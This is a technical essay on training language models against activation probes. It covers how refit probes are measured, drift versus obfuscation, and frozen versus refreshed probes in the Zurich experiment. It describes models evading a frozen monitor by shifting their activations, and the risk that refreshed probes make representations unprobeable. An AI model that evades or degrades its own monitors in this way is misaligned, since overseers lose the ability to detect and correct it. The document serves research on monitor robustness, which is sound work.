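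Repeating these steps on the original model with the same cases gives a baseline. Running the old probe on the trained model also helps. If the old probe has got worse but the refit probe matches the baseline, the information has moved. If the refit probe has got worse too, either the concept has become harder to read or there is a problem with the cases. A high refit AUROC doesn't show whether the model still acts on the concept.

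A developer should also make sure that the activations come from the right model. In the DPO experiment on Qwen3.6-27B described earlier, the software failed to load the trained weights and gave no error message. The first analysis therefore read the original model every time and produced identical probe scores at all four checkpoints. The experimenters found the fault and added a check that compares the output scores of the original and loaded models on a test input. The largest difference was zero before the repair and 0.654 after it.

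### Where the labelled cases come from

Ideally, a developer fits the new probe on the trained model's own answers. But if only 1% of these are bad, finding 250 bad answers means grading about 25,000. A probe refitted on fewer bad answers will score worse even if the model's representation has not changed.

A simple probe shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the probe's direction is the difference between the average bad and the average good activation. The activations have d entries, each with variance 1, and the true averages are a distance δ apart. With n₁ bad and n₂ good examples, the cosine between the fitted direction and the best one is roughly

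c = δ / √(δ² + d(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

and the probe's AUROC is Φ(cδ/√2). If d is 1,000 and the best possible AUROC is 0.90, a probe fitted on 750 examples per class reaches about 0.83. With 250 per class it reaches 0.76, and with 50 only 0.64. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the loss is usually smaller than this. Still, the developer should fit the baseline probe on the same numbers of good and bad cases as the refit probe.

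The alternative is to replay old labelled text through the trained model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* did this, and its refit probes came close to the original models' AUROCs. But the trained models had not written any of that text, so a probe fitted this way may show only that the model recognises harmful text when it reads it, which a harmless model would also do.

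*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises a similar concern about systems trained to interpret a model's activations. Such a system needs little information beyond the preceding text to predict the next words of a web page from the activations. Replacing web text with the model's own reasoning raised the system's benchmark score slightly, from 0.244 to 0.274 over three training seeds.

Fitting the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights can measure how much the probe gets from the text alone. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, recommends this comparison. In its most striking case, a middle layer scored 0.202 higher than the output layer, but the random copy showed the same pattern, so training could not explain it. If a random copy of a language model separates replayed harmful text as well as the trained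 model does, the refit result is little evidence of what the trained model has learned.

A developer can also label the situation instead of the answer. If a model used to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, the developer can label each prompt by whether it contains the trigger and read the activations just before the answer begins. These labels don't depend on how the model now responds. The probe then measures whether the model detects the trigger, which may be all that remains of the old behaviour.

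### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe can also score well by memorising its examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this using probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task assigned each distinct word one of 45 labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

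| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe performs as well as the linear one on the real task, but it can learn almost any labelling of the words. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. A comparison between two models could also depend on whether a developer measures accuracy or selectivity. If training makes individual prompts easier to identify, a refit probe may become more accurate even though the model doesn't encode the concept any more clearly.

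*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but argues that this control task doesn't resemble language, because it gives "love" a single label, although the word can be a noun or a verb, and because the best strategy is pure memorisation. Selectivity is still in use despite this criticism, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents it as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

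For a probe that scores whole answers, the nearest equivalent is to assign each prompt a random label. The probe can memorise a prompt and beat chance if answers to that prompt appear in both the fitting and test sets. If the developer has kept all answers to each prompt in the same set, the AUROC should be close to 0.5, and a clearly higher figure means that information has leaked between the sets.

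These results favour simple probes, but a linear probe can miss a concept that is still present. In Samanta and colleagues' toy networks, linear probes performed near chance after training suppressed an output. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still reached an AUROC of about 0.72, down from 0.93 before suppression. It makes sense to fit both kinds of probe and run the random-label control on each.

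### How large a difference has to be

A developer can find out what a refitted probe would score by chance by shuffling the labels, fitting the probe again and repeating this many times. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to test whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, points out that this captures variability from both the fitting and the test cases. For probes fitted by least squares, a thousand shuffles take seconds because only one matrix multiplication depends on the labels, but logistic regression has no such shortcut.

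The earlier formula for the standard error assumes that the developer tests a fixed probe on separate cases. With little data, many researchers instead use cross-validation, fitting several probes and scoring each case with one that was not fitted on it. This makes AUROCs vary more. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) allows for the extra variation by multiplying the standard error by 1.4. With 100 cases of each kind, this raises the AUROC needed for significance at the 5% level from 0.567 to 0.594.

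Choosing the best layer on the test set adds another bias. If 32 layers carried no information and their errors were independent, the best would still average an AUROC of 0.585 on a test of that size. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real bias is smaller, but it can still matter. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, choosing the layer on validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. A developer with too few cases for a validation set can record the best layer's AUROC for each shuffle and compare the real best-layer AUROC with those values.

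In the DPO experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, the experimenters fitted a new probe at each of 11 checkpoints to tell hallucinated answers from correct ones. The new probes' AUROC rose from 0.472 to 0.528 over 200 steps, while the original hallucination probe's stayed near 0.50. They concluded that the model had learned something along a direction that the original probes could not detect.

The numbers don't support that conclusion. The experimenters gave no sample size or error bars, and the first value is as far below chance as the last is above it. With 100 cases of each kind, both would be well within one standard error of 0.5. If errors at the two checkpoints are independent, the rise of 0.056 would reach two standard errors only with about 425 cases of each kind. The original hallucination probe was already at about 0.50 before the DPO training began, so training can't have caused its failure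 on these cases.

The experimenters also treated the smoothness of the rise as evidence, but successive checkpoints have similar weights and share the same test cases, so their errors would tend to be correlated. They reported that the AUROC climbed 2.6 times as fast in the second half of training as in the first, and took this as a sign that the model was reorganising its representations. But their published values rise by 0.026 over the first 100 steps and 0.030 over the second 100, which is about 1.2 times as fast.

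### Drift without a monitor

Even a large, well-measured gap between the old probe and the refit probe may have nothing to do with the monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes to two language models, updated the models in routine ways and reran the old probes. Most of the updates involving further training used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After such training, between 43% and 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC, depending on the method. Compressing a model without further training caused a loss that large in at most 3.3% of the probes.

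In the 42 cases where Duan also fitted new probes, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A linear map from the new activations to the old ones, like the translation used for sparse autoencoders, repaired all 111 failing probes without labels. The standard for a repair was fairly lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of what it had lost or get back above 0.70. A developer might attribute these failures to obfuscation, although no detector was used in the training.

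*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect. Ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-7B dropped by 8.1 points after the model was trained on just 256 refusal examples.

The developer can separate drift from evasion by using the control run described earlier, which has no monitor. If the old probe loses 0.12 of AUROC in the monitored run and 0.08 in the control run, the monitor accounts for about 0.04. The control has to use the same concept, because drift varies a lot between concepts. In Duan's tests, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the probes for refusal. The control should also read the same tokens. In a check of 12 cases, probes on the model's responses lost 0.082, while probes on the prompts lost 0.030.

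Developers sometimes compare the weights of the old and new probes instead of their scores, but a study of gorillas shows that this can be misleading. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, to tell individual gorillas apart. They fitted probes for an animal's sex to the model before and after this training. The probes did about equally well on both versions, with an AUROC of up to 0.91 on gorillas not used for fine-tuning or for fitting the probes.

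The cosine between the two probes' directions fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to about 0.25 in the last. Nolting and colleagues also applied each probe to the other version of the model. The probes still worked well through most layers and deteriorated only near the output, which suggests that the cosine alone overstates how much training moved the concept.

A cosine of 0.25 between the old and new probes may not mean that the representation moved. Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes had the same average cosine, although they all came from one unchanged model. Before interpreting a low cosine, a developer should fit two probes to the original model on different samples and measure the cosine between them. Running the old probe on the trained model and the new probe on the original model is more informative than the cosine.

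### Attributes recovered after adversarial training

The refit check predates today's language models. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried to train a network to classify tweets without encoding the author's race, gender or age. The network turned each tweet into a vector and used it to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. A second network, the adversary, was trained to predict the protected attribute from the same vector, while the first network was trained to produce vectors that made the adversary fail.

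The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance on this balanced data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a new classifier on its vectors, using the same architecture and data as the adversary.

| Task and protected attribute | New classifier, trained without adversary | New classifier, trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
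| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training had removed some of the information, but far less than the adversary's score suggested. With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error is half a percentage point, so chance can't explain even the smallest of these results. In the sentiment and race case, the new classifier scored even higher, 59.7%, on 166,000 tweets not used in the training. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" unless a separately trained classifier is used to check it.

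A year later, Elazar and coauthors withdrew part of the finding in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019). They repeated the gender and age experiments with a test set written by people whose writing was not in the training data. After adversarial training, the new classifiers' accuracy was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On blogs, hotel reviews, other social media and tweets from other collections, it was mostly close to 50%, though it reached 55.1% for age on blogs.

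The original data came from 436 Twitter users with up to 1,000 tweets each. A random split would probably have put many of the same people in both the training and test sets, so the classifier could have learned to recognise individual authors. Barrett and colleagues conclude more generally that the classifier relied on patterns specific to one sample. They didn't retest race, so the largest original result still stands, but only on data from a single source.

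The probes fitted without adversarial training also failed on most of the new collections. A developer who tests a refit probe on a new collection should test the baseline probe there too. If both fail, the original probe probably never learned the general concept, and the refit result can't show what training did to that concept.

### Behaviour that stops before its representation fades

A hidden-cognition experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct avoided the shortage of bad answers by labelling the prompts instead. Each prompt gave an invented user's details, such as gender, age and employment, followed by a request to explain a topic. The experimenter fine-tuned the model to use a form of the word "surprise" in its explanation whenever the details satisfied a particular decision tree. The model learned to do this with about 99% accuracy. Further fine-tuning on ordinary explanations then removed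 the behaviour almost completely.

At each stage, the experimenter fitted a linear probe on 1,000 prompts to predict whether the user's details satisfied the tree, and tested it on 500 others.

| Stage | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 74% |
| After learning the trigger | 100% |
| After the behaviour was gone | about 90% |
| After longer training on ordinary explanations | about 85% |

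The probe did better than guessing even at the start, because the model already encoded single details, such as gender, that correlate with the outcome of the tree. The final 85% is an average over two training runs and is about four standard errors above the initial 74%. So the later training had apparently not returned the model to its original state, even though its answers no longer showed the trigger.

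The source of the 85% is less clear. The model might still be evaluating part of the tree, or fine-tuning might only have made the relevant details easier to read. Fitting a linear classifier to the users' details would show how much those details explain on their own. The experimenter considered the experiment mostly uninformative for reasons like these, and would have preferred meaningless features that the model had no prior reason to encode.

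The experiment also lacked a baseline model that had gone through the last round of training without ever learning the trigger. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) shows why one is useful, using image classifiers that had to forget one of ten classes. A linear probe on the original network correctly identified 98.2% of that class's images. A probe on a network trained from scratch without those images still identified 45.1%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, because general visual features were enough to identify many of them. A probe can therefore score far above chance on a model that had nothing to forget.

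In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why representations outlast behaviour. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several equivalent ways. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half the expansion rules, to track what happened to the omitted half.

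The models soon almost stopped generating text with the deleted rules. But replacing a permitted expansion with an equivalent deleted one in the text a model read had almost no effect on its final-layer activations until after orders of magnitude more training steps. Until then, the models could still use deleted rules in the text they read to predict what came next. A refit probe on replayed text would therefore have found the old rules in models that had truly stopped writing them.

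The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate η. With the Adam optimiser, each update moves a weight by roughly η. If the updates all point in the same direction, the weight moves a distance D in D/η steps. If they point in random directions, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so moving the same distance takes (D/η)² steps. Halving the learning rate should then double the number of steps in the first case and quadruple it in the second.

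Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates and found that the behaviour followed the first pattern and the representation followed the second. This suggests that training pushed steadily against the behaviour, while the representation faded through accumulated noise. They also modified the loss so that it stopped pushing against outputs that were already very unlikely, and the representation still faded on the same schedule. Keeping the weights close to their original values could preserve the representation, while weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero, could make it fade sooner.

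The order was the same in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It almost stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that. Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation in two small open coding models, but only in some cases.

If this pattern holds more widely, a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate will usually leave the concept decodable, whether or not it changed the behaviour permanently. A successful refit is then expected, so the developer learns little from it about how well the training worked. The developer would learn more if the refit failed on the trained model but succeeded on the control model.

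Training against a probe may not follow this schedule. None of these runs penalised the models' activations, so only noise degraded the representations. Gradients that pass through a probe push the activations in a consistent direction, so the representation could change at least as quickly as the behaviour.

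## Updating the probe while training continues

A probe refitted after training can show that a concept has moved, but by then the frozen probe has already failed as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also tests refitting the probe during training, so that the penalty follows the representation as it moves. The experiments cover harmfulness in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and dishonesty in Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

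### The training loop

Before training, the researchers fit a probe on labelled text. For harmfulness, this is 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset with safety labels, and every token takes the label of its whole answer. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The current model writes answers to eight harmful and eight benign prompts.
2. The probe scores every token of these answers from the activations at layer 19.
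3. A token with score z adds a penalty of max(0, 1 + z). If there are several probes, their penalties add up.
4. The current model reads 16 ordinary instructions with reference answers. A second penalty measures how far its predictions of the answer tokens have drifted from the original model's.
5. The gradients of both penalties update the model while the probe's weights stay fixed.
6. The researchers leave the probe frozen, continue fitting it from its current weights, or discard it and fit a new one from scratch.

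The model therefore minimises

(1/|T|)·Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β·KL(p₀ ‖ p),

where T is the set of answer tokens and k numbers the probes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the current predictions p match the original predictions p₀, and grows as they diverge. The weight β was 16 for Mistral and Qwen and 4 for Llama. The updates changed only small added LoRA matrices.

To refit the probe, the researchers run the same 1,500 labelled answers through the updated model and fit the probe to the new activations. A linear probe gets 2,000 fitting steps when it continues from its old weights and 5,000 when it starts from scratch, which is ample for it to adjust between model updates. The researchers don't label the model's new answers, so the probe is trained only on the original 1,500, even though the penalty is applied to the new ones.

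The harmfulness runs lasted 50 steps, or 800 of the model's own answers. The dishonesty runs used probes at 16 layers and lasted 30 steps. Their labelled answers and training prompts both came from a part of the Liars' Bench dataset in which the model is instructed to deceive.

They picked the checkpoint from each run that gave the least harmful or most honest answers, considering only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on tests of knowledge, school maths and following instructions.

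### Why the moving probe was harder to evade

When the probe was frozen, the model mostly evaded the penalty through the shift described earlier. Plots of Llama's first five training steps show the activations of harmful and benign answers moving together across the fixed boundary.

Refitting removes the benefit of such a shift. In the earlier worked example, harmful answers average 2 and benign ones −2. A shift of −4 moves these averages to −2 and −6, both on the benign side of a probe with its boundary at 0. A refitted probe moves its boundary to −4, so harmful answers again score +2 on average and the penalty returns. The model can avoid the penalty permanently only by writing text that the refitted probe scores as benign, or by changing its representations so that this kind of probe can't separate harmful from benign text.

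The table gives average harmfulness on 40 prompts from ClearHarm, a test set not used to choose the checkpoints. The original models scored 0.73 (Mistral) and 0.76 (Llama).

| Model and detector | Frozen | Continued fitting | Refitted from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, linear probe | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B, 16 non-linear probes | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, linear probe | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
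| Llama 3 8B, 16 non-linear probes | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Updating the probe seems to matter, since the difference between frozen and updated probes is much too large to be noise. How it is updated doesn't seem to matter, since the differences between the two methods may well be noise. Neither method does better with both of Llama's detectors, and the Llama checkpoint with a continued linear probe is listed at 0.22 in the second-to-last comparison but at 0.35 in the paper's test of refusal removal, on the same 40 prompts.

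The updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting direction. Probes fitted to a single unchanged model can also point in very different directions, so this doesn't mean that the concept's direction in the model changed that much.

On the same 40 prompts, preference training (DPO) with 750 pairs of answers scored 0.15 on Mistral and a worse 0.52 on Llama. So updated probes did well for the amount of labelled data they used.

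The researchers measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. Qwen's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with linear probes, 0.70 with sets of 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with sets of linear probes. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented a declassified memo and a suppressed discovery, while a trained version replied that there was no credible evidence for the claim.

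These gains are probably real but somewhat overstated. With 100 test prompts, the rise to 0.63 is about 2.3 standard errors and the rise to 0.75 is about 4.2. But the researchers chose each checkpoint by its score on these same prompts, which inflates the scores. If 30 checkpoints were equally honest and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.10 more honest than it was. The actual bias must be smaller, because all the checkpoints answer the same prompts. The published honesty comparison includes only updated probes, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from updating.

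### What the updated probes cost

The probe penalty doesn't specify what a good answer is, which helps explain the disrupted text mentioned earlier. Such text was especially common on Mistral. When asked for a strategy for posting fake Amazon reviews, one model promised one and then counted from 1 to 61. Another, asked how to make counterfeit money, compared the reader to a river, a mountain and a painting. A harmfulness judge gives such answers a good score. Answers in the honesty runs, however, stayed coherent and on topic.

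The models did not become noticeably more reluctant to help with safe requests. Every trained model fully or partly refused at most 6% of 250 safe prompts from XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal.

A more serious problem appeared when the researchers fine-tuned four of the updated-probe Llama models on 400 benign conversations. All four became harmful again. One rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its usual refusal training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the new training overrode the small update that had made the models safer. A developer who relies on this method would have to repeat every check after any later fine-tuning, even on harmless data.

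Removing the models' refusal direction had much less effect. It raised the standard Llama model's score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained with continued fitting by between −0.03 and +0.07, which makes sense because these models hardly ever refused to begin with. Scores rose more, by 0.18 to 0.22, for three of the four models whose probes the researchers refitted from scratch.

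### The dispute over refreshing probes

Months before these results, Nanda argued in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that refitting a probe during training was more worrying than leaving it frozen. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one. But training against a probe refitted every 100 steps or so seemed likely to produce models whose representations are hard to probe at all, which might break other interpretability techniques too. Nanda also thought that refitting would "unfortunately" make the training more effective.

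A commenter objected, distinguishing three possible outcomes. The model may really improve, it may move its representation to a place where a refitted probe can still find it, or it may hide the concept from refitted probes as well. The commenter argued that Nanda accepts the risk of the third outcome when training starts, but gives no reason why that risk should be higher after the second has occurred. A model that has moved its representation once may well do so again, but perhaps only to places where a refitted probe can still find it. Nanda answered that repeated refreshing "will eventually break your ability to probe", because it puts much more optimisation pressure on "the property of being probeable".

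A simple model shows how both could be right. Suppose that in each round the model improves with probability a, becomes unreadable with probability c, and otherwise makes a recoverable move. With a frozen probe, a recoverable move is enough to end the penalty, so training can stop there. With a refreshed probe, the penalty comes back and another round begins. If the probabilities stay the same, the chance of ending with an unreadable representation is

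c / (a + c),

however many rounds it takes. If a is 10% and c is 1%, a frozen probe leads to improvement in 10% of runs and an unreadable representation in 1%. Refreshing raises these figures to 91% and 9%. So even if the risk per round never changes, as the commenter suggested, refreshing makes the worst outcome more likely as well as the best one. If the model has no honest option, a is zero and it becomes unreadable sooner or later, as Nanda predicted.

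The calculation assumes that the pressure ends once the model has improved. The penalty in the Zurich experiment roughly fits this assumption, because it is zero for any token that scores −1 or lower. But if a developer keeps training the model for other purposes, new bad behaviour can appear and start the process again.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post from March 2026, gives a different reason to distrust the method. It argues that reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task) probably involves circuits all over the model, while the probe reads only one direction. Gradient descent can rotate that direction slightly much more easily than it can change the circuits. The post therefore ranks passing gradients through a probe as the least promising of four ways to train on internals. This explanation fits the frozen-probe failure well, although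 the activations there shifted instead of rotating. But the successful runs also passed gradients through the probe, so the argument seems to apply only to a frozen probe.

The commenter who set out the three outcomes had proposed going further a few days earlier, under *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, by letting gradients flow through the construction of the probe as well. In the Zurich loop, the gradient treats the probe's weights as constants. A shift therefore looks profitable at each step, even though the next refit will cancel it. Suppose instead that the probe is a formula applied to the current activations. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of harmful and benign text, the score could be

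z = (μ₁ − μ₀)·(h − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2).

Shifting or rotating all the activations together leaves this score unchanged, so the gradient no longer favours either move. The commenter thought a model could still evade the probe with a non-linear encoding, but doubted that this would always happen. A more direct problem is that the gradient can now also lower the scores of harmful answers by pulling μ₁ towards μ₀, which makes the two kinds of text harder to tell apart. The proposal came without an experiment.

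Elazar and Goldberg's earlier work on tweets gives Nanda's prediction some support. Their adversary kept learning throughout training, and the tweet writers' race, gender and age became harder, but not impossible, to recover. They also tried restarting the adversary from new weights at regular intervals, but this worked no better than their other changes. Using five adversaries at once lowered a new classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8% in the sentiment task, and with ten adversaries the network could not learn its main task.

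Elazar and Goldberg's set-up pushed more directly against readability than the Zurich one. Their network was rewarded whenever the adversary failed on the labelled tweets, so the goal was to make the attribute unreadable. In the Zurich loop, the model is rewarded when its own answers score as benign, which it can achieve by writing benign answers. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary also learned alongside the network, without thousands of fitting steps between updates. It may have lagged behind, which would help to explain why it performed at chance while a new classifier did not.

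### Whether a new probe still works

The Zurich experiment allows a direct test of Nanda's prediction, because the researchers fitted new linear probes after all three kinds of training. The table gives the best layer's AUROC for harmfulness on 250 BeaverTails answers of each kind.

| Model and training detector | Original model | Frozen | Continued fitting | Refitted from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
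| Mistral 7B, linear probe | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B, 16 non-linear probes | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, linear probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, 16 non-linear probes | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

If refreshing the probes made representations harder to probe, the last two columns should be clearly lower than the frozen one. They are at most 0.01 lower, which is well within the noise. Training against 16 non-linear probes may have made representations slightly harder to probe, since all six of those results are below the original models'. But the drop is just as large with frozen probes, and the six results probably share the same test answers, so they aren't independent evidence.

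For dishonesty, new probes had AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99, compared with 0.99 on the original Qwen model. An AUROC this close to 1 changes little even when the probe separates honest from dishonest answers noticeably less well. If the scores are normally distributed, a 12% fall in the distance between honest and dishonest answers lowers the AUROC only from 0.99 to 0.98. The same fall would lower an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.85.

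Reporting only the best layer's score can also hide poor detection at the layer where training applied the penalty. In a toy network that could not do its task without the penalised concept, a new linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.62 at the penalised layer, while the concept stayed readable at later layers.

The Zurich researchers also fitted a new probe at every layer after every step, which is a better test. These probes could still detect harmfulness at almost every layer, but detection became harder at some later layers when the training probe was refitted from scratch. The abstract of *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, on a similar experiment, reports that a new probe still separated harmful from benign activations at every layer. The decline at some later layers is the only sign in these results of the damage Nanda predicted, so a developer whose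 monitor reads a late layer should check that layer specifically.

New probes worked on other text too. The researchers tested them with 100 examples of each kind from the fine-tuning prompts, the evaluation sets and an unrelated collection. For harmfulness, every AUROC was at least 0.91, and the changes from the original models ranged from −0.06 to +0.02. The largest drop, from 0.97 to 0.91, came on the fine-tuning prompts for the Mistral model trained with 16 non-linear probes. This drop is about two and a half standard errors if the errors are independent, but it is less worrying because it is the largest of 12 changes.

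Dishonesty was much harder to detect on MASK, the benchmark that showed the honesty gains. A probe fitted on Liars' Bench scored only 0.73 on MASK with the original model, and 0.72 and 0.69 with the two trained models. Training lowered the score only slightly, but the probe was already weak on the original model.

Even the unchanged harmfulness AUROCs are too low for a strong safeguard. If scores are normally distributed, a probe with an AUROC of 0.88 catches about 25% of harmful answers at a 1% false-positive rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.85 catches about 20%. Results were better on the other datasets, and some of the errors on BeaverTails may come from its labels.

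These tests mostly leave out the trained model's own answers, which a deployed monitor would read. Even in the test on the fine-tuning prompts, the original model wrote the answers. The few harmful answers that a trained model still gives may be unusual, because training penalised the ones that scored high. A probe could separate prewritten text perfectly and still miss those answers. An easy first step would be to fit and test a new probe on the output of the frozen-probe models, which still write plenty of harmful answers.

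The runs were also very short. They lasted at most 50 steps, half the interval between refits in Nanda's example, although the probe was refitted after every step. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model against probes for up to 400 steps and found that its activations drifted away from the probe only after reward hacking had become common. Their method was different, so the step counts don't compare directly, but a run of 30 or 50 steps could easily end before such a drift starts. Nanda predicted what would happen "eventually", and testing that would take much longer runs, with new probes at every layer along the way.

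## How to tell a removed concept from a relocated one

In the Zurich experiment, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness after every kind of training. If a new probe had failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because training may have removed the concept or left it in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

### When every linear probe fails

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. This holds for any convex loss function, such as the logistic loss that researchers normally use to fit probes. The paper's method, also called LEACE, relies on this theorem to delete a concept from activations with one linear edit.

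If the class averages coincide, no linear probe can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. Spreading a class's scores around their average cannot lower the average loss, so a probe's loss is at least what it would be if every case sat at its class average. Every case would then get the same score, which amounts to a constant guess. Conversely, suppose a constant guess is the best a linear probe can do under the logistic loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is then zero at that guess, which forces the class averages to be equal.

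A concept can satisfy this condition and still be present. In a simple four-point example, activations have two entries, x and y, each either 1 or −1, and the concept is present when x and y agree. The present cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the absent ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so both classes average (0, 0). This is the exclusive-or problem, a standard example of something linear classifiers can't learn.

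A linear score ax + by gives the present cases a + b and −(a + b), and the absent cases a − b and −(a − b). One pair usually lies further from zero. Its positive member then beats both members of the other pair and its negative member loses to both, so the AUROC is 0.5. If the pairs are equally far from zero, ties count as half and the result is the same. But the non-linear score

|x + y| = max(0, x + y) + max(0, −x − y)

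is 2 for the present cases and 0 for the absent ones, so its AUROC is 1. A network with two hidden units can compute it.

The choice of metric matters even in this tiny example. A linear probe that flags a case when x + y exceeds 1 classifies three of the four points correctly, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might think some linear information had survived.

Equal averages also don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 for every linear score, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Suppose nine in ten bad cases score 1, the tenth scores −9, and every good case scores 0. Both classes average 0, but a bad case outranks a good one 90% of the time. Logistic regression would miss this direction because, by the theorem, its best probe is a constant. After a LEACE edit, a linear probe fitted to the same data must therefore score exactly 0.5. This result follows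 from the arithmetic, so it is not evidence about new data.

A concept can also disappear from the class averages while remaining obvious within each topic. Suppose that bad answers score 3 and good ones 2 on topic A, while bad answers score 1 and good ones 0 on topic B. If a quarter of the bad answers and three quarters of the good ones concern topic A, both classes average 1.5. A linear probe fitted to this score detects no difference between the classes, even though the score separates them perfectly within each topic.

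He and colleagues found this pattern in chest X-rays. They used LEACE to erase whether a patient had a chest tube from image models' activations. The edited activations predicted chest-tube status less accurately than the diagnosis alone did, but they still predicted it among patients with the same diagnosis. The same problem occurred with photographs of celebrities in all four image models they tested. A developer who finds that a refit probe performs at chance should therefore also measure its AUROC within each topic and fit separate probes for the largest topics.

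### Information that a detector can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this dependence on the detector into a quantity. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all logistic regressions, and let f(Y|X) be the probability that a predictor gives to the correct label Y after seeing the activations X. The uncertainty that remains for this family is

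H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y|X)],

and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best constant guess:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

With two equally common classes, the best constant guess leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 leaves 0.15 bits, so the activations contain at least 0.85 bits of information usable by that probe's family. In the exclusive-or example, the usable information is 0 bits for logistic regressions and 1 bit, in the limit of large weights, for networks with two hidden units. Enlarging the family can't reduce the usable information, provided that the best constant guess stays the same. If the family includes all possible predictors, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

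Zero mutual information between a model's activations and a concept like harmfulness would be a poor definition of removal. The model's early layers usually preserve the text it has read, so a powerful enough detector could recover the text and classify it as harmful or harmless. Harmfulness would then never count as removed, whatever the training had done. Defining removal relative to a restricted family of detectors avoids this problem, so anyone who claims a concept was removed has to specify which detectors the claim covers.

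Xu and colleagues give the related example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Decryption greatly increases the usable information without adding any mutual information. Similarly, if one layer of a network holds the x and y of the exclusive-or example and the next computes |x + y|, linear probes fail on the first layer and work perfectly on the second.

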